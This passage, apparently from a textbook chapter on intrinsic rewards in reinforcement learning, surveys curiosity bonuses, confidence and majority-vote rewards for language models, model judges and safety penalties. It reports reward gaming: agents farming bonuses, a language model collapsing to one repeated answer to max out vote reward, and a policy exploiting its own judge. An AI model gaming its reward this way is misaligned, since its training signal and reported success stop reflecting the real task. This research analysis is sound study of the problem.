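On the random screen, the images of 0 and 1 each have a fixed target. The second network soon learns both targets and the bonus disappears, although the agent still can't predict which image will come next. The bonus remains high for observations unlike those ĝ has trained on, so RND can still reward randomness if the random source keeps producing unfamiliar images.

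*Learning progress* rewards an improvement in prediction:

bonus = error before training on the observation − error afterwards

For the random screen, this becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 once the network predicts 0.5. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this remedy in 1991, the same year he proposed prediction error as a bonus. Learning progress fades both when the network has nothing left to learn and when its training is stuck. Burda and colleagues note that computing it tends to take a lot of processing.

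*Information gain* measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about θ, the unknown facts about how the environment works:

bonus = H(θ before the observation) − H(θ after the observation)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and all biases are equally likely. The first toss gives 0.28 bits of information about the bias on average. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the next toss gives only about 0.007 bits, although its result is as hard to predict as the first. If the agent knows that the coin is fair, tossing it gives no information about the bias.

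Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a bonus should measure only uncertainty that more data can reduce. If it also rewards randomness, the agent wastes experience on places it already understands. A bonus that never fades can also change which policy is best. They prove that information gain converges to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment and its rewards, so the combined reward approaches the external reward. Calculating information gain exactly is usually impractical, so they compare approximations such as ensembles (groups of networks that tend to disagree when data is scarce). They report that a planner using such bonuses clearly outperformed other methods in tasks with sparse rewards.

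Even uncertainty that the agent can reduce may be irrelevant to the task. A television that repeats one long film would provide information gain until the agent had learned the whole film.

*Empowerment* rewards control over future states:

bonus = I(action; next state)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much the action reveals about the next state. If the agent chooses equally often among four actions that lead reliably to four different states, empowerment is 2 bits. If every action leaves the agent in place, empowerment is 0. Empowerment doesn't fade with familiarity, because the agent can have just as much control over a place it knows well. The agent would get no bonus from a television that shows static whatever it does, but it would get the bonus forever from one with a remote control that reliably selects channels.

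### Results on Atari games

*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested a prediction-error bonus on 14 Atari games. Agents learned significantly faster with the bonus than with *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. The game Montezuma's Revenge attracted the most attention. In it, the player has to collect keys and avoid deadly obstacles, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

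In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained PPO on six games with sparse rewards, using the external reward alone or adding either a prediction-error bonus or RND. The final average scores were:

| Game | External reward only | With prediction error | With RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
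| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The low score from the prediction-error bonus in Montezuma's Revenge is a real case of the noisy-TV problem. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent in a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next. As a result, the agent moved back and forth between two rooms.

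RND did much better, and one agent completed the first level after visiting all 24 rooms. But RND agents also *farmed* intrinsic reward by repeating events that earned it but didn't advance the task. Once they had collected the external rewards they could reliably reach, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations kept earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

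RND also did little to encourage long-term planning. The first level has six doors and only four keys, and each key works once. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate reward for opening other doors. The agents rarely stumbled on this strategy.

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether such gains carried over to other games. They added different bonuses to Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, and trained each version for 200 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, all the bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy exploration, and pseudo-counts from 2016 matched the newer methods at about 5,000 points. But on five of six hard-exploration games, the bonuses did only about as well as ε-greedy. On the easier games, pseudo-counts lowered the score in all but one, while RND and a prediction-error bonus only matched ε-greedy.

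These games were considered hard because an older, weaker algorithm failed at them. Improvements in the basic algorithm may therefore explain some of the progress that researchers had credited to bonuses. The comparison isn't a full test of RND, since it used about a tenth as many frames as the 2018 experiments and omitted other techniques that had improved their results. Ali Taïga and colleagues also tuned the bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge, which may have made the bonuses less suitable for other games.

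### Letting external reward limit the bonus

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the weight of the bonus during training. They look for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that earn as much external reward as possible. The highest possible external reward is unknown, so their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), estimates it with a second policy trained for external reward alone. The main policy trains on

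(1 + α) × external reward + bonus

α falls and the bonus gains influence when the main policy earns more external reward than the second policy, and α rises when it earns less. Unlike potential-based shaping, the method doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because it relies on estimates and approximations.

In a small navigation task, the goal was at the top of the map, and dots in a corridor at the bottom changed position in every attempt. Agents could keep earning an RND bonus from the changing dots throughout training. Agents with the RND bonus did worse than agents with only external reward, and EIPO did better than both. EIPO lowered α until the agent began to find the goal and later raised it.

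Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on 61 Atari games, estimating the probability that one method would beat another across the games. RND had a 0.49 probability of beating training on external reward alone, so it gave no overall advantage. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating external reward alone, and a 0.59 probability of beating a version of RND whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. In games where RND helped, EIPO performed about as well as RND. Preliminary tests with a different bonus gave less consistent gains, so EIPO may need separate tuning for each type of bonus.

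### The agent that skips an informative inspection

Atari scores depend both on what a bonus rewards and on how well the agent learns to maximise it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) isolates the first factor by calculating which policies are best under each reward.

One way to compare how well two policies explore is to test whether the records collected by one can substitute for the other's. The first policy explores at least as well as the second if a randomised procedure can use the first policy's records to reproduce the distribution of records that the second would have collected. The procedure must work in every possible version of the environment without knowing which one is real, and its error must approach zero as the first policy collects more data.

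Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off the machine's display. Play leaves the display on, and the display responds to button presses with random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. An agent that inspects loses no information, because it can simulate the display. Playing can't replace inspection, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring.

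Several bonuses nevertheless favour play. With a count bonus, an agent that inspects sees almost nothing but blank observations and earns about 2√H over H steps. An agent that plays and alternates between two buttons sees four symbols regularly and earns about 3.7√H. It earns more because it spreads its visits over four symbols, even though the bonus for each symbol shrinks with repeated visits. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy skips the inspection if H is at least 64. Rewards for surprising observations also favour play because the display stays unpredictable, and empowerment favours it because the buttons control the digits. Rewards for visiting many states or learning distinguishable skills lead to poor exploration in other small examples.

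Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs do better, but the measure of change matters. Suppose there are four unknown bits, so 16 equally likely possibilities. One option reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals only three, one at a time. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the full answer earns 15/16 for the correct possibility and 1/16 for each of the other 15, for a total of 1.875. Each bit in the partial answer halves the number of possibilities and earns 1, for a total of 3. Information gain ranks the options correctly, with 4 bits for the full answer and 3 for the partial one. The sum of squared changes in probability also ranks them correctly.

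Both of these rewards favour inspecting the alarm as long as there is a time limit or γ is below 1. Without either, they don't favour either mode, because every policy eventually gains 2 bits of information on average. A long silence also makes the agent nearly certain that the alarm will never ring. But Viteri and colleagues prove that if the number of possible environments is finite and the agent initially gives each a positive probability, a policy that explores strictly better always gets a higher undiscounted total of either reward. They also construct a score with this property for any set of possible environments, but no general algorithm can calculate it.

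These results support rewarding only reducible uncertainty, but they concern perfect maximisation and not what a trained agent would learn. They also don't measure external reward. If the task were to produce a certain digit on the display, skipping the inspection would be the right choice.

### Curiosity bonuses for reasoning models

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (June 2026), language models in training explore mainly by randomly sampling tokens. Since 2025, researchers have tested several ways to encourage more exploration. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term of limited size to the advantage, favouring tokens at points where the model's next-token probabilities are spread out. It reports gains that persist when the model gets many attempts at each problem. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) instead encourages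 differences between whole answers.

A language model can keep earning a novelty bonus by writing random strings, because almost any random string is new. This differs from the "noisy television" problem in games, where the environment can supply endless random observations. In text generation, adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so the environment adds no randomness.

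Visit counts are difficult to apply to text. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) converted each answer to a list of numbers and sorted these lists into cells. Most answers fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate how often a model has visited a state by using simulated coin tosses. At each visit, the state is paired with a new list of random values, each −1 or 1. A second network learns to predict the list, and its best prediction is the average of all the lists for that state. After one visit, the squares of the averaged values are all 1. After 100 visits, positive and negative values mostly cancel, and the squares average about 0.01. The average square estimates 1/N, where N is the number of visits, and the network can extend this estimate to similar texts.

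The bonus for an answer is the square root of the sum of these estimates over its tokens. With 10,000 equally novel tokens, the bonus is 100 times as large as with one. Taking the square root weakens the incentive to write long answers but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues therefore count only tokens with high estimates that occur next to one another, and exclude irrelevant material, such as program code in mathematical answers when the model can't run code. They report higher accuracy than strong baselines on solving mathematics problems and writing database queries.

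Dai and colleagues use the model's own surprise at an answer of T tokens:

bonus = −(1/T) Σ log π(token | preceding text)

This *perplexity bonus* is high when the model assigned low probability to its own tokens, so it rewards low confidence, whereas some other methods reward high confidence. Dai and colleagues limit the bonus to a fraction of the external reward's size so that it doesn't encourage strange but wrong answers. If a wrong answer receives −1 and the limit is half the reward's size, even the most surprising wrong answer receives −0.5 in total. They also reduce the bonus's weight during training.

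Another version of their method trains several critics on different samples of the data and rewards disagreement between them. This disagreement fell steadily during training, as expected if it measures how much experience the agent lacks.

In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, the perplexity bonus raised GRPO's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6 percent. Ordinary PPO scored 46.5 percent, a version with two critics scored 46.6 percent, and one with 16 critics scored 48.6 percent. With either bonus, accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended higher. The gains are modest, and the 50.6 percent comes from the best of four schedules for reducing the bonus, which the researchers compared on the same benchmarks.

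When Dai and colleagues kept the weight of the perplexity bonus constant, average accuracy was 48.2 percent, the same as without the bonus. The model was also less likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts on all three benchmarks where this was measured, although more exploration should have improved this result. The randomness of its outputs kept fluctuating, and training did not settle. This shows that the bonus could keep influencing the model without improving its accuracy, though it doesn't prove that the model was farming the bonus.

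## A language model's own confidence or judgment as its reward

The perplexity bonus rewards a language model for low confidence in its own words, in addition to an external reward. Since 2025, researchers have also tried rewarding high confidence without an external reward. This kind of training can use questions whose answers nobody knows. It helps only as long as the model's more confident answers are more likely to be correct. When they aren't, there is no external reward to correct the model.

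### Three ways to measure confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that trains on *self-certainty*. Before each token it writes, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a uniform distribution U and these probabilities:

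self-certainty = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ π(· | preceding text))

The sum runs over the T tokens of the answer. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the KL term at one position is the average of −log(V × probability) over the vocabulary. It is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the probabilities of some tokens approach 0.

Other methods reward low entropy, either of the full distribution at each position or through the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote:

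token-level reward = −(1/T) Σ H(π(· | preceding text))

sequence-level reward = (1/T) Σ log π(token | preceding text)

The sequence-level reward is the perplexity bonus with its sign reversed.

These measures can disagree. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. At one position the model gives two of them a probability of 0.49 each and the other two 0.01 each. At another it gives one token 0.9 and the rest about 0.033 each. Entropy is 0.79 at the first position and 0.43 at the second, so a reward for low entropy favours the second. Self-certainty favours the first, at 1.27 against 1.19, even though the two most likely tokens there are tied. Even so, in *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the policy and its updates, training on any of the three rewards lowers the model's entropy.

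*TTRL* (2025) uses a majority vote as the reward. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This requires final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers.

### Eight answers, five of them alike

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving 12 five times, 15 twice and 20 once. The majority reward is 1 for each 12 and 0 for the other answers, so the group's average reward is 0.625. The table compares the resulting unscaled advantages with those from an answer key.

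| Answer | Times given | Majority vote | Answer key, if 12 is right | Answer key, if 15 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 2 | −0.625 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

If 12 is right, the vote trains the model exactly as the answer key would. If 15 is right, the vote makes the correct answer less likely. If the model never gave the right answer, the answer key produces no update, but the vote still reinforces 12.

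*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* derives the best policy under a fixed vote when training also charges β times the KL divergence from the present policy:

new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of answering 12 by 2.72. If the model starts with a 0.625 probability of answering 12, three rounds raise it to 0.82, 0.92 and then 0.97. The probability of answering 15 falls from 0.25 to 0.12, 0.05 and then 0.02, whether or not 15 is correct. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

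The paper also presents a theorem that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if that answer always stays the majority and each update raises its probability. These conditions aren't quite enough, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1. The conclusion still holds for the full updates above, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for gradient ascent on a majority reward.

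Sharpening can raise accuracy without adding any knowledge. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems. On 70 of them, its most frequent answer is correct and appears 62.5 percent of the time. On the other 30, the correct answer appears 25 percent of the time, and a wrong answer is more frequent. A single sampled answer is correct about 51 percent of the time. If training makes the model always give its most frequent answer, accuracy rises to 70 percent, but the model can no longer solve the other 30 problems.

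Experiments on single problems fit this account. The scaling study used the sequence-level entropy reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on each of 25 mathematics problems separately. After training, the model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

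### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained a slightly larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They compared self-certainty with a majority vote and with the correct answers as the reward. The resulting scores, in percent, were:

| Reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | CRUXEval (reasoning about code) |
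|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, the majority vote worked nearly as well as the answer key as a reward, and self-certainty came close. Self-certainty gave the best results on both programming tests, although none of these models had trained on programming problems.

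Some of these gains probably reflect better-formed answers more than better reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which initially produced repetitive text, rose from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K after training on self-certainty. The model must already have been capable of most of the mathematics, since training on its own confidence could hardly have added that much ability.

Zhang and colleagues separated format from correctness by classifying 496 answers that Qwen2.5-3B gave to MATH500 problems. After 20 training steps, the number of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 260 to 288, while the number correct in any format barely changed, from 291 to 289. After 40 steps, both numbers were 261. (The paper's text gives 235 for the last count, but its breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.) The early gain therefore came entirely from format, and the model then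 gave fewer correct answers.

### What happens when training continues

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 answers per problem. With all three training sets, accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. With two of them, the peak matched that reached by training on the correct answers.

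The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy on this set peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the level eventually reached by training with the answer key, and then collapsed. At the same time, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The model then wrote essentially random tokens, followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Giving one answer to every question earns the maximum reward because all the votes agree.

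Sharpening alone doesn't explain this collapse. If each problem's initial majority answer only became more dominant, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the accuracy of the initial vote. Accuracy can fall below that level only if some majority answers change. They can change because the same network answers every problem, so updates from some problems alter its answers to others. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a period in which correct answers lose their majority. Its method monitors for this by tracking how often each problem's majority answer has recently changed.

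In the scaling study, researchers tuned four training settings for each of five confidence and voting rewards to try to prevent collapse, but nearly every version eventually deteriorated. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO dataset.

The rewards failed in different ways. One was the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favours short answers. With a probability of 0.9 per token, the reward is 0.35 for a ten-token answer and 0.00003 for a hundred-token answer. Both entropy rewards average over tokens, so a model can raise them by repeating easily predicted phrases. Models trained on these rewards gave increasingly repetitive answers. Training on self-certainty or the majority vote deteriorated more slowly.

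The damage can also spread to other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after they collapsed in mathematics training. Models trained with self-certainty or entropy as the reward concentrated their probability on very few tokens after collapse. Models trained with majority voting still scored about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, probably because they had learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the answer box while the reasoning before it stayed mostly intact. Collapse under majority voting can do more damage than this, since Shafayat and colleagues' model also stopped producing coherent reasoning.

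Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy decline much earlier, after about 20 steps, and eventually fall below its starting level. They attribute this to overconfidence, citing a drop in the use of words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a change of direction. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell by more than a third over 80 steps. But in Qwen3-4B it fell by about a sixth in the first 20 steps and then stopped falling, so this drop may not explain the whole decline in accuracy.

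### Conditions that delay or prevent collapse

Majority voting seems safer with a small training set. In the scaling study, training remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, reward rose while correctness fell. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that once the model has settled on an answer to every problem, every advantage is 0 and training has almost no further effect. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still vary, so a single habit that produces agreement on all of them earns more reward.

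This makes voting more suitable for *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it's about to answer. In the scaling study, accuracy on a competition test of 40 problems rose and then held steady. However, Shafayat and colleagues report only limited gains over a majority vote among the original model's answers.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried storing all the original model's majority answers before training, so that the reward no longer changed with the policy. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. Using only the easiest third of DAPO also greatly delayed the collapse, even when the researchers chose those problems by how often the model agreed with itself and not by correctness. A small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop training, since accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the held-out tests. One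 percent of DAPO was enough, but using known answers brings back some external checking.

The starting model matters too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed under prolonged training on self-certainty or majority voting. That model remained stable on MATH with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

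Models already trained to follow instructions usually gained little in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The researchers attribute this to the models' low initial entropy, which leaves less to sharpen. But high entropy doesn't make the gains last. In the scaling study, base models had higher entropy than versions with further training but collapsed sooner.

The same study proposes choosing models for ordinary reinforcement learning by how long they take to collapse. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting gained more from training on correct answers. The study defines collapse as the point where the reward's accuracy falls below 1 percent. Measuring that accuracy requires the correct answers, although the paper describes the test as needing no answer key.

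### How much of the gain needs an informative reward

A model's accuracy can also improve after training on wrong rewards. In one run, the scaling study trained a model on 32 problems for which almost all of its initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were correct, but accuracy on two competition tests had risen.

A related experiment is less convincing. The researchers trained the model on single problems where the highest reward usually went to a wrong answer, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But the researchers already knew that sharpening could correct these two answers, because training on the two problems directly had done so. Two selected cases are also weak evidence of how common such transfer is.

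In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested uninformative rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measuring its accuracy on MATH500. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and a reward for correct formatting alone by 13.8.

Random rewards carry no information about correctness, so their effects should cancel out on average. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* explains that GRPO's clipping can prevent this. Suppose training clips changes in a token's probability beyond 20 percent. A probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11 percent, to 1, so clipping limits only decreases. For a probability of 0.01, clipping limits both increases and decreases. Random updates can therefore favour tokens that the model already prefers, which sharpens its distribution. *Exploration vs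 Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy.

The reported gains may also be too large. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary on the paper, notes a claim that the original model scored 64.3 percent rather than 49.4. If so, and if the scores after training are right, the gain from random rewards would shrink to 6.5 points, the gain from rewarding correct answers would shrink to 14.2, and the gain from the format reward would disappear. Random rewards would then have produced a little under half the gain from rewarding correct answers, instead of almost three-quarters. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting the original model with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

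*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another possible explanation, attributing unreliable results in this field to test problems leaking into the models' training data. The effect also depends on the model, since spurious rewards didn't work for Llama 3 or OLMo 2. An accuracy gain from confidence or voting is therefore weak evidence that the reward identified correct answers. A run with random rewards on the same model is needed to estimate how much the information in the reward contributed.

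*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) argues that training with majority-vote rewards can track training on verified answers, but it describes the conditions under which training without labels succeeds as unsettled.

### Models that grade answers

Developers can ask a model, possibly the policy itself, to judge a finished answer instead of measuring confidence while the answer is being written. This helps when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the Countdown puzzle, for example, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding (7 − 3) × 6 = 24 may take several attempts, but checking it takes one calculation.

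*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained two small models on Countdown puzzles, rewarding each model according to its own verdict on its solutions. Both solved more puzzles than models trained on the sequence-level entropy reward. The verdicts became less accurate at around step 200, which the researchers interpret as the policy exploiting its own judge. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50 percent, while the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just above 60 percent to over 80 percent. Training worked with two judging prompts for this version but only one for the base version.

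The study classifies this as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers. That seems to overrate its reliability, because a model judging its own work can make mistakes that a compiler wouldn't, and training changes the judge along with the policy. The study also cites DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model trained with its self-verification results as a reward.

Large systems use judges for tasks without a single correct answer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers against a written list of criteria. DeepSeek-V4 also acts as its own judge, while Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes the criteria and ranks the answers in a tournament. The developers don't report whether the judges' scores are *calibrated*, so that, for example, about 80 percent of answers scored 0.8 are correct.

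### A calibrated judge during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration while a policy was training. Their judge, a separate model with 26.1 billion parameters, sees a problem and an answer and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. The researchers average this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust it:

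adjusted log-odds = 1.036 × original log-odds − 0.556

A probability of 0.8 becomes 0.71. The two constants were fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and the judge was kept fixed during training. The figure of about a hundred labels in the abstract comes from separate tests, not the training runs.

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on 5,584 MATH problems. It generated 25,600 answers over 100 steps, and the researchers compared every score with the answer key. They grouped the scores into ten ranges and averaged the gap between each range's mean score and its share of correct answers. This calibration error was 0.074. A comparison judge that used the same model, but took its probabilities from ordinary next-token predictions, had an error of 0.141 in a separate run.

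The calibrated judge's mean reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of drift. The comparison judge's mean reward was 0.09 to 0.13 below that accuracy.

On MATH500, training with the calibrated judge raised the policy's score from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, and training with the answer key raised it to 76.9 percent. With random rewards it reached only 72.8 percent, a change within the noise. Most of this model's gain therefore depended on an informative reward.

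The comparison judge reached 75.5 percent, and its difference from the calibrated judge was also within the noise. One reason may be that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the advantages don't change if a judge scores every answer 0.1 too low. Ranking correct answers above wrong ones within a group matters more. When only one of eight answers was correct, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3 percent of the time and the comparison judge 52.3 percent. In 57 percent of the groups, all the answers were correct or all were wrong, so a better ranking couldn't help there.

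The judge's probabilities tracked accuracy less closely on hard problems. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the original model for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The reward combined the judge's probability with partial credit for the steps before the first error. The judge's mean probability was 0.28, but only 17 percent of the answers were correct. With partial credit, correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than the answer key's 1 and 0. The policy reached 74.1 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.3 percent when trained with the answer key, a difference within the noise. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9 to 10 percent, which suggests that the judge was overconfident from the start and that the policy hadn't learned to exploit it.

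The study tested each reward in one run, using a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and only mathematics problems. The judge was about 15 times as large as the policy, so the policy may simply have been learning from a stronger model. The researchers' own company, FuturixAI, made the judge. The run was short compared with the 400 to 600 steps that Shafayat and colleagues' model took to peak, although the two studies used different numbers of answers per step.

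Like the stored votes, this judge stayed fixed as the policy changed, which removes one way training can collapse. But a fixed proxy can still fail under stronger optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tested fixed reward models in 2022, and the true reward still fell once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

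## Penalties for danger, side effects, length and departure from a reference policy

A designer can try to limit this kind of failure by penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point. This penalty is one of several intrinsic penalties that training subtracts from the external reward. Some signal the risk of events that are too rare or too harmful to learn from directly. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that can learn to avoid accidents without experiencing them. Other penalties cover what the external reward leaves out, such as damage to objects unrelated to the task or the cost of generating a long answer. A penalty that misses the harm won't prevent it, and one that is too strong may cause the agent to stop doing the task.

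### A learned fear of catastrophe

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that a large negative reward for each catastrophe isn't enough to stop a deep Q-network (DQN) from repeating catastrophes. A DQN is a neural network that learns by Q-learning from stored experience. Once the agent avoids catastrophes, they make up an ever smaller part of that experience. The network then forgets how bad they were, and the agent returns to them.

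Their method, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network F that scores how likely each state is to lead to a catastrophe within k steps. After a catastrophe, the last k states go into a danger store, and the earlier states of that attempt go into a safe store. F trains on equal numbers of states from both, with a target of 1 for danger and 0 for safety. The danger store keeps old examples, so F doesn't forget them. The target for Q-learning becomes

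r + γ max Q(next state, a) − λF(next state)

With λ = 0.5, a next state that scores 0.4 lowers the target by 0.2.

F overstates the risk when catastrophes are rare, because half of its training examples are danger states. For example, if 1 percent of the states the agent visits come shortly before a catastrophe, a perfectly trained F would give a score of 0.5 to a state whose risk is also 1 percent.

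In one test, the agent moved along a hill and earned more reward the higher it stood, but fell off if it went past either end. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to turn back before falling, but later switched to always climbing. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying stored catastrophes more often, without a fear network, did not help.

When the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, a small k worked in some runs and failed in others. In the failed runs, F rose above 0 only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore set k to 20 for this task.

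They also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, treating each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the score in all three. In Asteroids it also reduced the number of deaths, but in Seaquest the agents died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agents may have learned to trade deaths for points.

Intrinsic fear can also change which policy is best, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, F is exact, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. The agent then loses at most λε in average reward per step. With λ = 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. On the hill, λ was 40, so the same ε would allow a loss of up to 0.8, close to the maximum possible loss of 1.

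A second theorem allows for errors in F, which shrink as the amount of data grows. It assumes that the data come from the states the policy visits, and the paper's appendix adds an error term for changes in those states as the policy learns. F may therefore be wrong in a new kind of state. If it gives a low score to an unfamiliar hazard, only a catastrophe will correct it, and if it gives a high score to a harmless place, the agent may stay away and never discover the error. The experiments didn't test either case. F needs examples of catastrophes, so the method can't prevent the first ones, though it can stop an agent from repeating its mistakes.

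### A price that rises while harm exceeds a limit

With intrinsic fear, the designer has to guess a suitable λ. A designer who can specify how much harm is acceptable can let training find it instead. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for each step in contact with a hazard, and a limit d on the average total cost of an attempt. A *cost critic* then learns to predict future cost in the same way that an ordinary critic predicts future reward. Each critic yields an advantage for every action, and the policy trains on

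reward advantage − λ × cost advantage

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier λ as a learned price for violating the limit. After each batch of attempts with an average cost of c, training updates it with a step size η:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(c − d))

Suppose the limit is 25, the average cost is 40, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.01. The multiplier rises to 0.5 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.65. For an action with a reward advantage of 0.3 and a cost advantage of 0.5, the combined advantage falls from 0.05 to −0.025, so training now makes the action less likely. If the average cost then drops to 10, λ returns to 0.5 and training makes the action more likely again.

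Multipliers often oscillate like this. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains that the usual update accumulates past violations, so λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. The paper adds one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. Its method achieved the best results on Safety Gym at the time. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both updates as special cases of a controller that also estimates and offsets disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulations.

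Another cause of instability is that the best multiplier for a fixed policy changes abruptly at the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training chooses λ to minimise λ(d − c). This expression is a straight line in λ, so the exact answer is 0 when c is below d and the highest allowed value when c is above it. Adding a quadratic term, ρλ²/2, makes the response gradual:

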